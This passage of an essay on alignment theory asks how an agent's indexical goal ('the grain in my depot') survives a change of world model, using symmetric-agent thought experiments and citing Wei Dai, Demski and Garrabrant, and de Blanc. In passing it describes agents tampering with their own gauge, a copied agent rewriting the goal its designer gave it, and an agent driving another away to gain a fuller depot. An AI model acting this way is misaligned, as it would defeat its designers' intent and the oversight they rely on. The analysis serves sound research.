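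A's old model could play the part of Alice and its new model the part of Bob. If the stock isn't changing, each reading of A's gauge reveals it, so "the stock in my depot" is a natural variable and the new model must contain it in some form. But the theorem assumes that the two sides already agree on which observations are which. In the new model, the variable is the stock in D if the readings are A's and the stock in D′ if they are from A′. Checking that the models predict the same readings can't settle whose readings they are, because both agents get the same ones.

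*The Plan*, Wentworth's progress report for 2025, describes natural latents as a "major foothold" and a first piece of a theory still to come. In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), someone who has been studying this work complains that it has too few examples and that the mathematics is only loosely connected to them. Indexical concepts such as "my depot" would be worth adding to the examples, since they can fail to carry over to another world model even when every other concept does.

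### Marking one agent as "me"

The simplest remedy is to label one agent in the model "me". The half turn is then no longer a symmetry of the model, because it would move the label, and "the depot that 'me' draws on" fits only one depot.

But what justifies A in putting the label on one agent and not the other? Demski and Garrabrant describe a proposal in which an agent represents what it knows about itself by introspection separately from what the universe might be like, and connects the two with a "bridging hypothesis". A's label would be such a hypothesis, but everything A has observed supports "I am the first agent on the list" exactly as well as "I am the second". Demski and Garrabrant doubt that the proposal has the right structure, and note that babies don't seem to learn this way.

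A may not need any evidence. Suppose it has one button that calls a delivery to the nearer depot and another that calls a delivery to the farther one. If A puts the label on the first agent in its list, it works out that the "near" button will add grain to the first agent's depot, which it counts as its own, and presses "near". If it puts the label on the second agent instead, it reasons the same way about that agent's depot and presses the same button. Before A used the model, nothing tied the first entry to the west or east side of the plain, so whichever entry A marks comes to stand for A.

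A can go wrong by using the label inconsistently. If it puts the label on the first agent when it states its goal and on the second when it predicts the effects of its buttons, it will press "far" and fill the wrong depot.

The label can also be wrong if the entries in the model already stand for particular things. Suppose a shopping centre prints the same floor plan for two entrances, with a red "you are here" dot at the west entrance on both copies. The dot will be wrong at the other entrance, so it is usually added once the plan is up. The same thing happened, in effect, to B, the copy of A that a machine made at the other end of the plain. If A's model marks "the agent beside Granary" as "me", B wakes up with that mark in its memory although it is beside E, and has to correct it by looking around. So the agent's present contact with its surroundings justifies the mark, which can go out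 of date when that contact changes.

### Leaving the link outside the model

We could instead rely on that contact directly, without trying to represent it. Let *U*(*w*, *x*) be the amount of grain, when the world is in state *w*, in the depot that *x* draws on. This function mentions no particular, so we can write it into the impersonal model. In a state *w* where D holds 12 units and D′ holds 10:

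- *U*(*w*, A) = 12;
- *U*(*w*, A′) = 10.

Both agents can have the same function in memory, since we score a goal by looking at whoever holds it. The model doesn't supply *x*, and doesn't need to, because A's gauge reads D, A's program runs in A, and that program can move only A's legs.

Wei Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, asks how selfishness could work in a mind, given that nobody is born with a detailed description of himself in his brain. A reader replies that pointing at oneself doesn't need such a description, and compares it to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into a file to look. The number leads to different data if we copy it to a computer with different files, but to the same data if we carry the whole computer to another room. Another reader suggests that evolution would produce a utility function "with an index pointing to myself" even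 from random beginnings, since agents that look after themselves tend to survive.

Wei Dai lists three designs for a selfish agent. It might value certain perceptions of its own, as AIXI does. It might have a detailed description of itself built into its goal from the start. Or it might begin by caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. On the symmetric plain, only the first design makes A favour itself. The description built into the second fits A′ just as well. Under the third, A never stops caring about A′, because A′ has made every observation that A has made.

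The first design raises the worry about tampering with the gauge again. Demski and Garrabrant call for "stable pointers" to what we value, which would refer to it indirectly without giving the agent a reason to interfere with what they refer to. They credit Daniel Dewey with a partial answer. An agent that wants a high output from a box will try to tamper with the box, but if an agent uses the box to judge its plans, the box will give a low score to plans for tampering with it. Similarly, A can use its contact with D to settle which depot counts, and then judge its plans by how much grain they would put there. A plan to jam the gauge at 100 adds no grain, so it scores badly.

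A programmer who relies on the link still has to choose when the contact should count. If the depot that counts is whichever one A will draw on later, A can succeed by moving to a fuller depot, perhaps by driving A′ out. If it is the depot A draws on now, moving doesn't help.

AIXI never has to find itself in a model because, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, its design treats the environment as though it had a slot for the agent. This also means that it can't think of itself as part of the world. One of Wei Dai's readers explains that AIXI considers only computable universes and isn't computable itself, so none of the universes it considers can contain it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that such failures occur, concentrating on a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and perceptions together. *Embedded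 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also has agents predict their own actions, so an agent's beliefs about itself affect its beliefs about its environment, including other agents that are trying to predict it. This gives an agent a model of itself, but it predicts only its own stream of actions and perceptions, so the live link is in place before the modelling begins.

### An egoist about to become two

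Wei Dai objects in his post that an agent of the first design isn't reflectively consistent, meaning that it would want to change how it makes decisions. In the counterfactual mugging puzzle, it would want to commit to a payment before a coin toss, but it refuses to pay once the coin has landed. When a reader asks for another objection, he gives a related one about copying, which he thinks may be easier to accept. Suppose a machine is about to copy you, and one of the two resulting people will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for himself and 2 units for the other. If you care only about your own perceptions, you would prefer the 2 units before the copying, since you expect to go on as both people. But the person who chooses will also care only about his own perceptions, so he will take the 1 unit. You therefore have a reason, before the copying, to turn yourself into an agent with different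 values.

This is a serious problem for anyone designing an agent that someone might copy, because the agent may rewrite the goal the designer gave it, but it doesn't show that the goal was indefinite. The two copies disagree because each has a definite answer to who "me" is. The argument also works only if there is an earlier self who cares about both copies. A and A′ have always been two agents, so neither has a past self who wanted both depots full.

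Wei Dai doesn't think the right response is obvious even where the argument applies. An agent of his third kind would freeze its values as they are now, because that is the best way to satisfy them. A person might instead think it was a mistake to let observations change his values, and go back to his earlier ones. If he went back to the values he had before his first observation, he would no longer be selfish.

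### Dropping the indexical

The remaining remedy is to give A an impersonal goal, such as a high total across all the depots that agents draw on. The impersonal model's states can be scored by this goal without any mark, and "12 and 10" scores the same as "10 and 12", as the symmetry requires. A copy of A would share this goal, so copying would give A no reason to change it.

But this only avoids the problem if A's goal was general to begin with. A's old model had only one depot, so "my depot", "the depot" and "every depot" gave the same score in every state, and we can't infer from *U* alone which of them A wanted to fill. After the discovery they can give different scores, and a method such as de Blanc's, which uses only the two models and *U*, can't determine which one A meant. We would have to look at why A had the goal. The total is the better translation if A's builder wanted to feed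 as many agents as possible, but a poor one if A wanted grain because it gets hungry, since grain in D′ doesn't feed A.

De Blanc hopes that programmers will translate an agent's goal into every model it might come to use before they turn the agent on. A programmer who wants A to fill D could then paint D's door red and include the colour in the old model. The best map would have to match the red door in one model with the red door in the other, which would break the tie unless someone had painted the door of D′ red at the same moment.
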